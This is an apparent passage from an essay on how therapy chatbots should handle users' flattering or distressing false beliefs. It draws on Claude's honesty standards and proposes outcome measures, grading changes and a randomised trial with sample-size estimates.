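*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes the high standards of honesty Anthropic intends for its model Claude. According to *Enterprise Sycophancy* (2026), Anthropic wants Claude to be tactful without being dishonest, and considers it dishonest to placate people with deliberately vague answers. Anthropic also rules out white lies, which, as Mowshowitz notes in *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework*, many good people tell. Claude could therefore let Oliver's remark pass, but couldn't agree with it or answer his direct question with "everyone has their strengths".

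Anthropic makes an exception for what it calls performative assertions, such as arguing as devil's advocate. This allows a common therapy exercise. If Leo asked Claude to play a lawyer defending his work, Claude could make the best case for him without lying, because both would know it was an exercise.

### Measuring what else changes

Even a carefully designed chatbot will sometimes misjudge whether a belief helps or harms someone, so developers need a way to notice these mistakes. They would have to measure users' self-esteem, daily functioning and several biases before people start using the chatbot, at intervals while they use it, and again six months or a year after they stop.

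Researchers should also measure biases that the chatbot doesn't target, or they could miss compensation. A reasonable set would cover how people explain successes and failures, how much control they think they have, how their predictions for the coming month compare with what happens, and how hostile they are towards others. To check for self-enhancement, researchers should record people's self-ratings separately from their test scores or appraisals.

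Records, where they exist, measure functioning better than questionnaires do. A chatbot user may say he is coping well while his bank statements show he is gambling more. Researchers could also check whether users finish the courses they start, which would help identify anyone whose overconfidence had been making up for procrastination.

Average results can improve even when some users are harmed. If 80 of 100 users gain 0.3 standard deviations in self-esteem and the other 20 lose 0.5, the average rises by 0.14. Something like this may have happened in the study by Yang and colleagues, where positive feelings hardly changed on average but rose in 32% of participants and fell in 29%. The study had no comparison group, so it is impossible to tell how many of those changes were due to chance.

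Developers should therefore report how many users' self-esteem falls by, for example, half a standard deviation or more, and compare that with the number in a group whose beliefs nobody challenged. They should treat such a fall as a possible harm and have someone contact the user, but it isn't always harmful. Oliver may feel bad for a week after an honest conversation and then recover, and the gambler may think less of himself while his family's finances improve.

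Researchers could also change how they grade replies. In a study like the one by Rządeczka and colleagues, graders could read a short description of what the belief does for each invented patient, and give full marks to a chatbot that identifies a harmless belief and leaves it alone. To check that the chatbot had identified the belief, graders would need to see its answers to the five questions as well as its reply.

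### A trial of selective correction

Only a randomised trial could show whether selective correction is better for people. Researchers could recruit adults who have both a distressing false belief and a flattering one that a test or appraisal contradicts, and randomly assign each person to one of three chatbots. The first would correct both beliefs. The second would correct the distressing belief but challenge the flattering one only if it failed the five questions. The third would listen and offer support without correcting or praising anything, much like the supportive chatbot that Menzel and colleagues propose as a comparison for overit.

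The conversations should be equally long and equally warm, or people might do worse with the first chatbot just because it was unpleasant. Researchers would also have to check that the flattering belief had weakened. If it hadn't, the trial would show only that chatbots have difficulty changing people's minds.

The expected difference between people who used the first chatbot and people who kept their flattering beliefs depends on how losing such a belief affects people.

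| What happens when the belief goes | Other biases | Self-esteem and daily life |
|---|---|---|
| **It wasn't protecting the person** | No change | No lasting harm, and perhaps better decisions |
| **The person misses the belief itself** | No change | Lower mood or self-esteem |
| **Unmasking** | No change | Worse results, mainly among people with an opposing bias, such as procrastinators |
| **Compensation** | Another bias grows, such as blaming other people | Self-esteem may hold up while relationships suffer |
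| **Spillover** | People rate themselves lower in areas the chatbot never mentioned | Self-esteem falls further than the correction alone would explain |

More than one of these could happen at once, and the supportive chatbot would help to separate them. If correcting "I ruin everything" raises people's general opinion of themselves, people using the selective chatbot should rate their work higher than people using the supportive one. They might even end up with a more inflated view than they started with, which would also be spillover, this time from correcting a harmful belief.

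The trial would need an ethics committee's approval, because some participants might lose beliefs that protect them. Researchers should exclude anyone at risk of suicide, tell participants that the chatbot may question favourable beliefs as well as painful ones, and stop the trial early if too many people get worse.

The number of participants needed depends on what the researchers want to detect. With the usual 5% significance level and 80% chance of detecting a real effect, each group needs about 16/*d*² people, where *d* is the difference between the two groups in standard deviations. Detecting a fall of half a standard deviation in self-esteem would take 64 people per group. But if a fall of that size raised depression by only 0.08 standard deviations, as the longitudinal studies of self-esteem imply, detecting the rise would take 2,500 people per group.

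Self-esteem is therefore the more practical main outcome, though a fall in it would not by itself prove that anyone's mental health had suffered. Researchers would also need to recruit about 230 people per group to finish with 64 if 72% dropped out, as in the pilot by Lavelle and colleagues. Those who stayed might be the ones who hadn't minded the correction.
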